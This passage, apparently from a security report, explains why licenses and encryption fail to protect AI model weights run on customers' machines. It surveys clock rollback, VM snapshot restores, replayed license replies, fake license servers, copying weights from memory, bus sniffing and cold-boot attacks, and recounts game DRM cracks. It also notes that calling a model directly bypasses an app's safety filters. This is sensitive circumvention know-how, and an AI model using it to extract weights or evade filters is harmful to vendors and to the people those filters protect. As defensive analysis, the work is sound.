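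This arrangement is stronger in one respect than the key wrapping described earlier, where a modified client could save its wrapped key and open it again without the server. If an ephemerizer held the private key instead, a saved wrapped key would be useless after the expiry date. For speed, however, Perlman's file system can get its file keys at startup and keep them in memory, so it doesn't need the ephemerizer again until it restarts. Similarly, a licensed model that has loaded doesn't need the server to unwrap its key again until it restarts.

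Perlman acknowledges that her design doesn't prevent users, or the file system itself, from copying and storing the decrypted data. She suggests that someone could combine it with a tamper-proof reader, but her system doesn't include one.

In *Vanish*, Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009) tried to do without the trusted service, which they thought had discouraged people from adopting Perlman's approach. Their program encrypts a message with a random key, splits the key into pieces, and scatters them across a file-sharing network of more than a million computers, which routinely discard stored data after eight hours. In one recommended setting, there are 50 pieces and any 45 are enough to rebuild the key, so nobody can rebuild it once more than five have disappeared.

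Vanish, like Perlman's design, does not try to stop a recipient from keeping the readable text, and Geambasu and colleagues acknowledge that no such system can. They assume that everyone with legitimate access to a message trusts everyone else. They designed Vanish to protect old messages from someone who looks for them later, such as a lawyer with a subpoena.

Within a year, two research groups had broken Vanish even for that purpose. *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker could join the network under many false identities and record the pieces before they expired. Computers in this network copy their stored data to new neighbors, so each false identity needed to stay in one place for only about three minutes before moving on. The attack could recover the keys to more than 99% of messages. Geambasu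 and colleagues had estimated that an attack of this kind would cost around $860,000 a year, but Wolchok and colleagues put the cost of their most efficient version at $5,900.

The network discarded its pieces on schedule, but the attacker had already copied them. A customer with a licensed model has an easier task, because the first unlock puts the whole key on the customer's machine.

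## Clocks, rollback and replayed licenses

A client can enforce a license's expiry date only if it has the current time, and a limit of ten runs only if it has a count of the runs already used. The encrypted file doesn't change, so both must come from the customer's machine. A user who controls that machine's clock and disk can get around both limits without changing the vendor's software.

Film distributors faced this problem before AI vendors did. Under Microsoft's *License and Policies* for PlayReady, its DRM system, a client that receives an expiring license must have a *trusted clock*, compare the clock's time with the expiry date, and refuse to decrypt after that date. Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* adds that a client without such a clock may not handle time-limited licenses at all. The IETF's *RFC 9124*, on updating small internet-connected devices, defines secure time more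 generally. A local clock must only move forward, even across power cuts and software updates. Time from a remote source must be authenticated and correct to within a known margin.

### A clock set back

Suppose the 72-hour license expires on Thursday at 09:00. On Friday the user disconnects the machine and sets its clock to Wednesday morning. The client compares the clock with the expiry time and treats the license as valid for another day. The user can repeat this on Saturday.

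In *SoK*, a survey of clock security, Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) explain why software can't simply trust the clock. The hardware counts ticks from the moment the machine starts, and the operating system converts that count into a date, so anyone who controls the operating system controls the date. Nasrullah and Anwar distinguish "time travel", in which the clock jumps, from "time warping", in which it runs too fast or too slow. A clock running at half speed makes a 72-hour license last 144 hours without ever moving backward.

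The simplest defense is for the client to save the latest time it has recorded and refuse to run if the clock later shows an earlier one. PlayReady permits this and calls it an *anti-rollback clock*. The clock can use any time source, as long as the client periodically checks that the time has advanced. This detects a user setting the clock back from Friday to Wednesday, but not a clock that runs slowly or one that the user sets to a minute after the last recorded time whenever they start the machine. The defense also requires the saved time to remain intact, and it is usually stored on the user's disk.

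The check can also lock out honest customers. If a computer's clock is wrongly set to next year when the client first runs, correcting it looks like an attack. Microsoft's older Windows Media system let vendors have a license deleted or disabled when the clock moved backward. Both options were off by default, according to Microsoft's *Time Restrictions*.

A stronger defense is to get the time from the vendor in a signed message. PlayReady's other trusted clock, the *secure clock*, is a tamper-resistant hardware clock that gets the time from an online service. Since PlayReady 4.5, the license server can supply the time itself. The server can also check the client's clock before issuing a license. In an example from Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies*, the server refuses the request if the client's clock differs from its own by more than an hour.

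A signature proves which time the server sent, but not when the message arrived. If an attacker delays a genuine message by a day, the client's clock will be a day slow, and the signature will still be valid. The client can limit this error by rejecting replies that take too long, but it has to measure the delay with its own clock. It also depends on that clock between server messages, which can be three days apart under the 72-hour license.

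Hardware isolation gives only limited protection against clock tampering. Intel's SGX creates protected areas called *enclaves* inside an ordinary processor, but its source of time lies outside them. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) report in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* that Intel's function for reading trusted time from an enclave has been deprecated since 2020. Some designs use the clock in a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a separate security chip found in many computers, but an attacker who owns the chip can configure it to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest setting, a 72-hour license would last almost 107 hours.

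In the Triad protocol, several enclaves share a common time and consult a remote time server when necessary. Each enclave calibrates its clock by asking the server to wait for a set period, such as one second, before replying, and counting processor ticks until the reply arrives. An attacker who controls the operating system can't read these encrypted messages but can delay the replies to the longer requests. If the delay makes the enclave count two seconds' worth of ticks for a one-second wait, its clock will run at half speed from then on.

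Fast clocks cause a different problem in Triad because each enclave adopts a peer's time if it is later than its own. In experiments with three enclaves, Bettinger and colleagues showed that one compromised machine could push the honest machines' clocks far ahead. In a licensing system, that would make honest customers' licenses expire early.

A newer protocol corrects this by using peers only to check a clock, never to set it. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the protocol withstood the known attacks on Triad. It still needs a remote time server and a majority of machines whose operating systems the attacker doesn't control. A group of machines owned by competing firms might provide that majority, but a customer who owns every machine in the group can compromise them all.

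Protected virtual machines do better because Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect the processor's tick counter even from the software that manages the virtual machines. But the counter measures only elapsed time, so the client needs a trustworthy date again after a restart.

### A machine restored to an earlier state

A virtual machine is a simulated computer whose entire contents the user can save as a *snapshot* and restore later. If the user takes a snapshot on Tuesday, while the license is valid, and restores it on Friday, the saved license, run count and latest recorded time all return to their Tuesday values. If the user also sets the clock back to Tuesday, the client has no local evidence of the rollback. If the license instead allows ten runs, the user can get all ten back without changing the clock, by restoring a snapshot from before the first run.

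*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues) calls this kind of attack *rollback* and distinguishes it from replay, in which the adversary sends an old message to a recipient that still has its records. In a rollback attack, the adversary returns the recipient's own records to an earlier state. Signatures and encryption don't expose the rollback, because the old records are genuine.

In an example from Microsoft's guidance, a user rents two films, one with a license that expires at the end of August and the other with a license that expires at the end of September. The user copies PlayReady's whole store of licenses, later sets the clock back to August 1, and restores the copy, and both films play. Microsoft therefore recommends adding a start date to every license. The September film then will not play while the clock is set to August, and the user needs a different copy of the store for it. This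 becomes laborious with hundreds of films. A customer with one AI model needs only one copy, so a start date protects the model's vendor much less.

Isolated hardware has the same weakness, because it protects a program while it runs but leaves stored data on an ordinary disk. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman point out in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that once the power is off, someone can replace that data with an older version without being detected. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap in protected virtual machines. Rollback affects the model as well as the license. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) warn in *CVM-Store* that restoring old weights can bring back known vulnerabilities, such as a hidden backdoor that the vendor has since removed.

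The standard defense is a *monotonic counter*, a number in protected hardware that programs can increase but never decrease or reset. Suppose the counter is at 7. When the customer starts the model, the client raises the counter to 8 and saves 8 with its updated records. At the next start, the client compares the saved number with the counter. If the customer has restored the older records, the saved number is 7 but the counter is still at 8, so the client does not run the model.

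The counter has to be stored where the user can't restore it to an earlier state. Cloud providers often give a virtual machine a software TPM, which can be rolled back along with the rest of the machine. *SvTPM* (2019) addresses this by moving data that must never revert, such as the number of failed password attempts, into hardware counters.

Counters can also lock out honest users. If the power fails after the client raises the counter to 8 but before it saves the new records, the two will never match again. Parno and colleagues designed Memoir to avoid this. It keeps a short summary of all past requests in the TPM's protected memory. After a crash, the program can repeat its last request from the saved state, but it can't accept a different one. This lets an honest user recover, while an attacker who restores the old state can only get the same result again.

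Memoir also had to work around the limits of the TPM hardware. The TPM specification of the time required a counter to accept only one increase every five seconds. The chip's protected memory would wear out after about 100,000 writes, or in less than 28 hours at one write per second. One version of Memoir writes to this memory only twice each time the machine starts, but relies on a backup power supply.

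*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) found similar limits in Intel's SGX counters. Each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory became unusable after 1.05 million writes. That is ample for a license that renews once a day, but a client that counted every answer, at one per second, would wear out the memory in about 12 days. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery from the machine also deleted all the counters, which is a more serious weakness for licensing. If the client treats a missing counter as a new installation, a user can start over by deleting the counters. If it refuses to run, an honest customer with a dead battery needs help from the license server.

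ROTE has several machines store one another's counters. After a restart, an enclave requests its latest counter value from the other machines and compares it with the saved records. An update on a local network took 1 to 2 milliseconds. To undo an update, an attacker has to reset every machine in the group. This is strong protection when the machines have different owners, but a customer who owns all of them can reset the whole group.

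The vendor could keep the counter on its own server, where the customer can't alter it. Sommer and colleagues use an outside counter service for protected virtual machines because these machines have no suitable counter of their own. An offline client can't check a counter kept on a server.

A counter can protect the record of the latest time seen, which prevents the user from restoring an older one. But even a perfect counter doesn't supply the time, so a slow clock still makes the license last longer.

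### A genuine reply presented again

The user can also record a message from the license server and reuse it. Suppose that on Monday the server sends a signed reply permitting use for 72 hours from receipt. On Friday the user disconnects the machine and presents the same reply to the client. The signature is still valid because the vendor created the message. If the reply instead has a fixed expiry of Thursday at 09:00, reusing it on Friday works only if the user also sets back the clock.

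The nonce in each request prevents this simple replay because the server copies the nonce into the signed reply. Monday's reply contains Monday's nonce, so it doesn't match Friday's request.

Rollback can undermine this defense too. If the user takes a snapshot while the client is waiting for a reply, the snapshot contains the nonce. When the user restores the snapshot, the client will again accept the recorded reply to that nonce.

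A nonce depends on an exchange with the server, which doesn't happen during offline use. Microsoft's *License Nonce* explains that when PlayReady keeps a license only in memory, the client rejects any license whose nonce doesn't match its latest request, which stops an attacker from replaying one license indefinitely. When the client stores a license for later use, the nonce instead prevents an attacker from filling the device's storage by sending the same reply repeatedly. The client has to accept a stored license without asking the server again, so it has no new nonce to compare. The same is true of the 72-hour license between renewals. The nonce proves that the reply at hour 24 was fresh, but if the machine then goes offline, only the clock and the saved records limit the license's use at hour 60.

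### Imitation license servers

A user can also run a fake license server and, on a machine they own, redirect the client's requests to it. If the vendor doesn't sign its replies, the fake server only has to copy their format. Signing them with a secret that the client also holds is little better, because the user can extract the secret and sign new replies with it.

Public-key signatures solve this problem if the client is unmodified. The client contains only the key for checking replies, so the imitation can't create a valid signature, and if it sends an old reply, the nonce won't match. But the user can remove both checks, or replace the vendor's public key with their own so that the client accepts the imitation's signatures.

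*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) tests this weakness. In one version of the scheme, the program refused to run a model without a valid credential, but the model ran normally once the researchers bypassed the authentication step. The full scheme also binds the model to the user's key, which increased average running time by only 0.33%.

A fake license server can't supply the content key unless someone has already extracted it, so its approval alone is useful only to a customer whose machine already has the key.

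Vendors can get more protection from a nonce by having their own server check it. In the Weight Custody Manifest, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes, the key server sends a fresh, single-use nonce that the customer's machine must include in its attestation. The server rejects old attestations, and the user can't edit the server's code. The server also encrypts the content key so that only the environment that produced the attestation can decrypt it. An attacker who forwards another machine's attestation therefore receives a key they can't decrypt.

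This protects the release of the key, but later checks still depend on the client and its clock. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) notes that no check can recall weights that someone has already extracted.

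## Why decrypted weights can be copied from memory

Trusted clocks, counters and nonces protect the license, but someone who has copied the plaintext weights can run them without one. In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) survey attacks on models that run on phones and other small devices. They note that attackers who can read a device's memory rely on the plaintext appearing there eventually, however many times the vendor has encrypted the model.

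### From the disk to the GPU

On a machine with a separate graphics card, the client reads the encrypted file from disk, decrypts it in main memory, and sends the weights to the GPU's memory over a connection called the PCIe bus. As the model runs, the GPU copies small pieces into a faster *local memory* next to its computing units. The 140 GB model needs at least two GPUs with 80 GB each, so the client splits the weights between them.

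| Location | Form of the weights | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted | Only someone with the content key, although anyone with access to the disk can copy the file |
| Main memory | Plaintext | An administrator, a debugger with sufficient rights, the host of a virtual machine, or someone who can get at the memory chips |
| PCIe bus | Plaintext, unless the hardware encrypts the traffic | Someone who attaches recording equipment |
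| GPU memory | Plaintext | An administrator, through the GPU's driver software |
| GPU local memory | Plaintext, a few megabytes at a time | On some GPUs, another program that runs afterward |

The client can erase the copy in main memory once the GPUs have the weights, but the copy in GPU memory has to stay. On phones and many laptops, the processor and GPU share main memory, so the weights never cross a bus to a separate card. A vendor could protect main memory and the bus by delaying decryption until the weights reach the GPU, but the GPU would still need plaintext for its calculations.

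### Ordinary tools for reading memory

An operating system normally keeps programs out of one another's memory, so that a game, for example, can't read the passwords in a web browser. But the operating system itself can read every program's memory, and it lets administrators do the same.

Software developers depend on being able to inspect a program's memory. A *debugger* attaches to a running program, pauses it, and displays or changes its memory, which helps programmers find bugs. A *memory dump* is a copy of a program's memory saved to a file. Operating systems can create one automatically when a program crashes, so the developer can examine it later. A laptop that hibernates similarly saves its main memory to disk. Owners can use debuggers and memory dumps on any ordinary program on a machine they administer, including the vendor's client, even if the license agreement forbids it.

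Supplying the client inside a sealed virtual machine doesn't protect the decrypted weights if the customer runs the host, the software that manages virtual machines. The host provides the virtual machine's memory and can normally read it without logging in to the virtual machine. A snapshot of a running virtual machine can also include that memory.

Thistle, a security company that sells protection for models on small devices, acknowledges in its documentation that any program with sufficient privileges can dump plaintext weights from an ordinary program's memory. Its product decrypts the model in a protected part of an Arm processor and lets only programs with an approved signature read the result. Thistle warns that a privileged attacker can bypass this check entirely unless the rest of the device is locked down by restricting debugging and requiring system software to carry a valid signature.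 A manufacturer can impose these restrictions on a device it builds, but a customer who administers their own server can usually turn them off.

Hardware attached to the machine can also copy the weights. Devices such as network cards can read main memory directly, without involving the processor, because this is faster. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a system for protecting language models on phones, therefore guards against malicious use of such devices as well as against an owner or app that takes over the operating system.

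### Why the weights are easy to find

A program can make a 32-byte key hard to find by scattering its bytes around memory, using them briefly and then wiping them. It can't do much of this with 140 GB of weights. They occupy most of the memory the program uses and have to stay there while the model runs, so someone can copy them at any time during a session that lasts for months.

The weights also have a recognizable structure. Common frameworks for running models, such as PyTorch, keep a record of each tensor's dimensions, number format and location. The readable header of a CryptoTensors file gives an attacker similar information.

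*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use these records to recover models for forensic investigations. In its example, a self-driving car that continually retrains its own model misreads a traffic sign and crashes, and investigators need the exact version it was using. The processor can't directly address GPU memory, so the method uses separate images of main memory and GPU memory. The weights are stored one after another in GPU memory with no marked boundaries, but the records in main memory show where each tensor begins and ends. The researchers recovered all 30 test models with 100% accuracy, then ran them in a new process. Recovery took up to about six hours, although the largest model had only 94 million parameters.

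*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) is a later paper by some of the same researchers that covers larger models. They also recovered the code that defines a customized model, since the weights may be unusable without it. They recovered and reran all 21 of their test models, including Llama 2 with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The recovered models performed as well as the originals, or very nearly so. For the Llama models, however, the researchers judged this by reading the output on 100 text samples, a weaker test than the accuracy scores they used for image models.

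The method also works on models that are encrypted in storage, but it assumes that the hardware doesn't encrypt memory and that the model runs on a common framework. A vendor could make recovery harder by writing its own framework. Renaming the layers wouldn't help much, because the program still has to call standard GPU operations. A licensed customer already knows which model they licensed, so they have an easier job than a forensic investigator, who may have to work out what kind of model it is.

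### The copying argument

A more general argument applies to any lock made only of software. Sattath (2022), in *Uncloneable Cryptography*, considers companies that want to sell programs that work offline but can't be shared. He argues that ordinary computing can't enforce this, because a pirate could make a perfect copy of the whole computer, including its disk, processor and memory, and both computers would then have a working program. Applied to a licensed model, the argument runs as follows:

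1. After the first unlock, the machine can run the model while disconnected, at least until the license expires.
2. A disconnected machine receives nothing from the vendor, so it already contains everything it needs to produce answers. Call the complete contents of its memory, disk and processor its *state*.
3. The state consists of ordinary bits, and a user who can read them can copy them without changing the original.
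4. An identical machine with the same state can also run the model.
5. The license check is part of the state, so the user can change it.

Copying the machine's state gives the user a second machine with the same license expiry date. Changing the license check removes that date. A user who has located the weights in memory can skip both steps by loading the weights into an inference program that has no license check.

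Data centers already copy the state of running programs so that the programs can resume after a failure. Meta, for example, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 GPUs. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that saves everything a program has in main memory and GPU memory, without changing the program. In a test on an H100 GPU that was training an 8-billion-parameter model and using 54 GB of GPU memory, saving the job took 77 seconds and restoring it took 39. GPU memory accounted for 97% of the saved data.

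The restored program needs the same number and type of GPUs as before. A licensed client could also stop running if it detects a new device identifier, but the user could change this check like any other.

The argument applies only if the user can read the whole state. Hardware that hides secrets from its owner can prevent this for as long as its protection works, and quantum information, Sattath's own subject, can't be copied in general. The argument also gives no estimate of the work involved. If the vendor has obfuscated the client, an expert may need a long time to change the license check or find the weights.

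Requiring a constant connection doesn't protect the weights if the server sends only permission, because a modified client can run them without it. To prevent this, the server would have to perform part of the calculation for every answer, which would make the customer almost as dependent on the vendor as with a hosted model.

A customer therefore needs only one authorized session to copy the weights. They can do this on the first day and keep renewing the license normally for months, so the license server detects nothing unusual. If the vendor then revokes the license, the compliant client stops within 72 hours, but the copied weights keep working.

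### How long a copy takes

At 5 GB per second, saving the 140 GB model to a fast drive takes 28 seconds. Saving a complete running program can take longer. Stoyanov and colleagues saved 56 GB in 77 seconds, about 0.7 GB per second. At that rate, 140 GB would take a little over three minutes.

Uploading takes longer still, about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The user can shorten the upload by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Rounding shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 GB, which uploads in just under five minutes.

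| Version | Size | Copy at 5 GB/s | Upload at 1 Gbit/s | Slowest connection that can upload it in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes per weight | 140 GB | 28 s | 19 min | 4.3 Mbit/s |
| 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 7 s | 5 min | 1.1 Mbit/s |

A shorter license doesn't prevent copying. Even a one-hour license leaves time to upload the full model three times at 1 gigabit per second. The upload can also finish after the license expires, because a copy saved in the first minute remains readable. The customer's company might notice an unusually large upload, but the vendor doesn't normally monitor the company's network, and copying to a portable drive creates no network traffic.

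### Core ML, where the key stayed hidden

A vendor can keep the key secret and still lose control over how people use the model. Apple's Core ML, the framework that iPhone apps use to run AI models, lets developers encrypt a model before they distribute it. Pastuszak (2026) examined this protection for the security firm Securing in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*. When the app first launches, it downloads the key from Apple's server and stores it on the device. Apple's DRM system, FairPlay, handles the key and the decryption, and Apple has heavily obfuscated the relevant code.

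Pastuszak worked out how Apple lays out the encrypted file and some of what the app sends when it requests the key, but he couldn't extract the key, so he couldn't decrypt the file. Instead, he attached a debugger to the running app, supplied his own inputs and called the prediction functions directly. He describes the approach as ugly but says it lets him use other people's encrypted models.

The researcher didn't recover the weights, and he still needed the app, running on a device that could unlock the model. He had no copy to post online, so in this test Apple's encryption did protect the developer against the most damaging kind of theft. But one researcher's failure to extract a key is limited evidence that nobody can.

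The result is less reassuring for preventing misuse, because a person who wants harmful answers needs only a way to question the model. Someone who can call the model directly can bypass any filter the app applies to users' questions. Answers can also help someone imitate the model. Nayan and colleagues describe attacks that train a substitute on many collected questions and answers, without reading the original weights.

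### Reading the hardware

Someone with administrator rights can usually read the weights without special equipment. Hardware attacks matter more when the buyer has the device but not those rights, or when the manufacturer has protected the software well.

Main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but more slowly when it is cold. A *cold-boot attack* exploits this delay to read data the machine was using just before it lost power. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) tried one on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, connected to an Intel accelerator for AI models. The models used OpenVINO, whose encryption made no difference because the Raspberry Pi had to decrypt each model before sending it to the accelerator.

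The attack recovered the architecture every time and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%, using equipment that cost less than $10. Across six models, the copies lost at most 0.5% of their accuracy. A neural network can tolerate a few slightly wrong weights, but a single wrong bit makes a decryption key useless until someone corrects it. The results depended heavily on temperature, and a chip 20 degrees warmer yielded only 62% of its contents. When Won and colleagues simulated the higher error rates reported in earlier cold-boot research, accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Further training restored most of the lost accuracy, even without the original training data.

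Won and colleagues reported the problem to Intel in March 2021, and Intel recommended secure hardware enclaves. The researchers point out that cheap computers like the one they tested may not have them. Hardware that encrypts main memory is a more direct defense, but TrustZone, the Arm technology that Wang and colleagues use in their phone system, doesn't encrypt memory, so they exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model. File encryption protects the model on a lost laptop if the laptop was off. If someone steals the laptop while the model is loaded, the plaintext weights are still in memory, where a cold-boot attack could recover them.

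Weights can also be copied as they cross the bus between the computer and the GPU. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020; not the CryptoTensors group) considers a vendor that licenses a model to run on a customer's premises, where an insider wants to avoid the annual fee. The researchers assumed that the computer and the GPU were each well protected but that the traffic between them was unencrypted. By recording this traffic while the model processed a single image, they reconstructed three models on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. Each reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes, and every copy matched the original's accuracy on 10,000 test images.

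The largest of these models had 15 million parameters, so the 70-billion-parameter model is more than 4,600 times larger. The recording device could store only 4 GB of traffic in each direction, which was too little even for a 500 MB image model and its accompanying control data. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues suggest using a device with more memory or recording the model in parts. Nayan and colleagues tried to reproduce published attacks but could not rerun Hermes, which they list as having no public code.

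Encrypting the bus traffic would stop the attack, but ordinary GPUs couldn't do this in 2020. Some newer data-center GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can encrypt the traffic when they run in a protected mode. Older and consumer GPUs lack this defense, and the vendor has to make the protected mode a condition of releasing the key.

A program can leave data in GPU memory that another program can then read. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) recovered images from leftover GPU memory and cited earlier work that had found leaks in several kinds of memory on NVIDIA GPUs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found a similar flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google confirmed it in some Imagination GPUs. A program without special privileges could read what another user's program had left in local memory. On one AMD GPU, this exposed about 181 MB each time the other user queried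 a 7-billion-parameter chatbot.

That was enough to reconstruct the chatbot's answers accurately, but not to steal the model. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that even the final layer's weights were too large to copy completely, so their attack identified which public model was running and used a downloaded copy of its weights. An attacker would have no such copy if the vendor kept its weights secret. The leak therefore threatens people who share a GPU more than it threatens the vendor, because a dishonest customer of the vendor can read GPU memory in easier ways.

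By February 2024, Imagination had released a fix, Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 processors. An Apple laptop with the older M2 was still vulnerable when Sorensen and Khlaaf retested it that January, and AMD was still working on a solution. NVIDIA and Arm said their current GPUs were not affected. Later fixes reached users unevenly. Freexian's *CVE-2023-4969*, a page that tracks the flaw in Debian Linux, lists the firmware as fixed in newer releases but still vulnerable in an older one, bookworm.

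## How such locks have fared in phones, games and video

Commercial products give a better idea of how often such locks fail in practice than laboratory attacks do, because researchers who copy weights in a laboratory can choose which machine to attack. Phone apps have carried encrypted AI models for years, and publishers of games and films have used locks and license servers for much longer.

### Encrypted models in phone apps

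In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 popular Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone, for tasks such as recognizing faces and reading bank cards. The developers of 602 of these apps, or 41%, had left the models unencrypted, so anyone who downloaded the app could extract them. Encryption was more common in China, where 66% of the apps with models on the store 360 Mobile Assistant used it, compared with 26% on Google Play.

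The researchers then picked 82 protected apps, ran them on their own phones and tried to copy the decrypted models from memory, allowing about two hours per app. Most of the apps never ran a model, often because they required a local phone number or bank account to register. The model ran in 29 apps, and the researchers recovered it from 18 of them (62%, although the paper prints 66%).

Many apps use the same model from the same supplier, so the 18 successful extractions affected other apps too. Sun and colleagues counted 347 apps that used the same models with the same protection, about 40% of all the protected apps. They didn't repeat the extraction in each one, but a copy from any of them would do. One model, which checks that a camera is showing a live person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. A fraudster with a copy could study it to find images that fool it.

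Some developers added further protection. A lending app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package. Another app encrypted both the model and the code that ran it. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of features that the model takes as input. The researchers got usable models out of all three, because each app had to undo every layer of protection before it could run its model.

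The 62% is not a reliable estimate for protected apps in general. The researchers favored widely used models and apps they could easily get running, which probably raised the figure. But they deliberately kept their attack simple, and a more skilled attacker might have succeeded on some of the 11 apps where theirs failed. The sample is also old, and none of the recovered models listed in the paper was larger than 20 MB. The 140 GB model is 7,000 times that size, although copying it would still take only minutes.

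Sun and colleagues reported their findings to 12 companies, and five replied. One hadn't known that its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for hardware that could.

Later work supports the main finding but suggests that the attack is less dependable than 62% implies. Nayan and colleagues list 25 published attacks on models in phones and other small devices, and could reproduce eight, including this one. Most of the others had no public code. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on several apps, and it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some copies were unusable because they lacked information about the model's inputs and outputs. Other apps used unfamiliar decryption code, and the attack captured no valid model from them.

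These failures delay the attacker, but at least some of them aren't permanent. Huang and colleagues filled in missing information by observing what data the app exchanged with its model. To watermark models in apps that were already on sale, they had to take each model out, alter it and put it back, which they managed in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. Most developers still leave their models unprotected, so the result mainly reflects this lack of precautions. When developers do protect their models, Huang and colleagues consider theft impossible to prevent in theory without system-level protection such as a trusted execution environment.

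### Copying the license instead

Suppliers such as SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, sell ready-made models to app developers. Sun and colleagues found that the supplier's software checked a license before decrypting the model, much as in the schemes described earlier. But developers usually left the license file unprotected inside the app, so someone could copy both the encrypted model and the license into their own app without having to break the encryption.

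The researchers found 60 cases of different companies using the same license, including one license that 12 companies shared. They thought illegal use was likely but couldn't confirm it.

Prices collected from Face++, another Chinese supplier, give some idea of what control is worth to a supplier. A license with *offline authorization* cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year and let unlimited devices run the model without a network connection, but the supplier couldn't count the devices or tell whether somebody had stolen the license. With *online authorization*, each device first had to identify itself to the supplier, and a package of up to 10,000 authorizations for one face-analysis product cost $10,000. The supplier could then count devices and charge for them, but a thief could still use up part of a paying customer's allowance unnoticed.

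### Games that depend on a server

Game publishers have tried much stricter check-ins. When Ubisoft released *Assassin's Creed II* for PC in March 2010, the game required a permanent internet connection, even though it was a single-player game. Within days, attackers flooded Ubisoft's servers with traffic and locked out some paying players. By the end of April, pirates had a version that ran without the servers.

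Electronic Arts had a similar experience with *SimCity* in March 2013. Its servers were overloaded at launch, and the developer said the game needed them because they did part of the calculation. Within two weeks, a player had modified the game to keep a city running offline, and the company released its own offline mode a year later. By contrast, *Diablo III* (2012) controlled monsters and treasure from its servers, so a copy of the program from a PC was not a complete game.

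Most single-player games run entirely on the player's machine. Many publishers protect them with Denuvo, which belongs to the security company Irdeto. Denuvo ties license checks into the game's code and makes that code hard to alter. According to Operation Sports, it used to contact a server only when the player first launched the game and after a change of hardware or software.

Pirates get around a game's lock in two ways. A *crack* removes or disables the checks inside the game, while a *bypass* leaves them in place and supplies the responses that satisfy them.

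Denuvo's protection has lasted much longer in some games than in others. Schneier (2017), in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, noted one early failure, but according to Tom's Hardware, the product later gained a reputation for being nearly impossible to crack. *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, released in March 2025, went uncracked for about a year. *Mortal Kombat 1*, released in 2023, was not fully cracked until September 2026. One reason for such delays is that few people can do the work. Notebookcheck reports that pirates had depended almost entirely on one anonymous cracker, voices38, and that the process remains technical and slow.

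In late 2025, pirates calling themselves MKDev and DenuvOwO developed a bypass that worked on many games, so pirates no longer had to take each game apart. Tom's Hardware explains that it installs a driver deep in the system, which intercepts Denuvo's checks and responds to them. The bypass works beneath Windows, at the level of the software that manages virtual machines, so the game can't easily detect it.

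Denuvo's protection of *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* lasted only a few hours, according to TechSpot, and DSOGaming reported a bypass for *Pragmata* the day before its official release. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken* lists *Assassin's Creed Shadows* among the games whose protection was defeated by the new method. By early May 2026, pirates had reportedly cracked or bypassed every single-player game that Denuvo had protected. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* attributes this claim to the crackers themselves, who excluded virtual-reality games. Irdeto had promised at the end of March to strengthen protection for the affected games without slowing them down.

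The bypass requires users to turn off some of Windows's security features, so many prefer a full crack, which takes longer to make. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) says that voices38 took about a month to crack *Pragmata*.

### A check-in every 14 days

The game publisher 2K responded with periodic reauthorization. VGC's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* describes a token in *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns* that expires after 14 days. The game then won't load until the player gets a new token online. In the notation used earlier, L is 14 days and G is zero.

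Tom's Hardware argues that the bypass can't imitate this check, because the check needs a genuine reply from Denuvo's servers. That is true of a bypass, which has to supply a convincing answer, but not of a crack that removes the check altogether, and voices38 was already releasing such cracks for other games. Techdirt complains in *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) that the new rule mainly annoys people who paid.

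Denuvo also went to court, suing the cracker voices38 in California on September 14, 2026, over 26 games, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the games, so it relied on a US law against breaking digital locks, which lets anyone harmed by the breach sue. As far as Van der Sar knew, the company had never sued a cracker in a US court. Denuvo didn't know who voices38 was, but it listed a Discord ID, a Reddit account and seven accounts on the game store Steam. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that voices38 responded on Reddit that "Everything will continue as normal".

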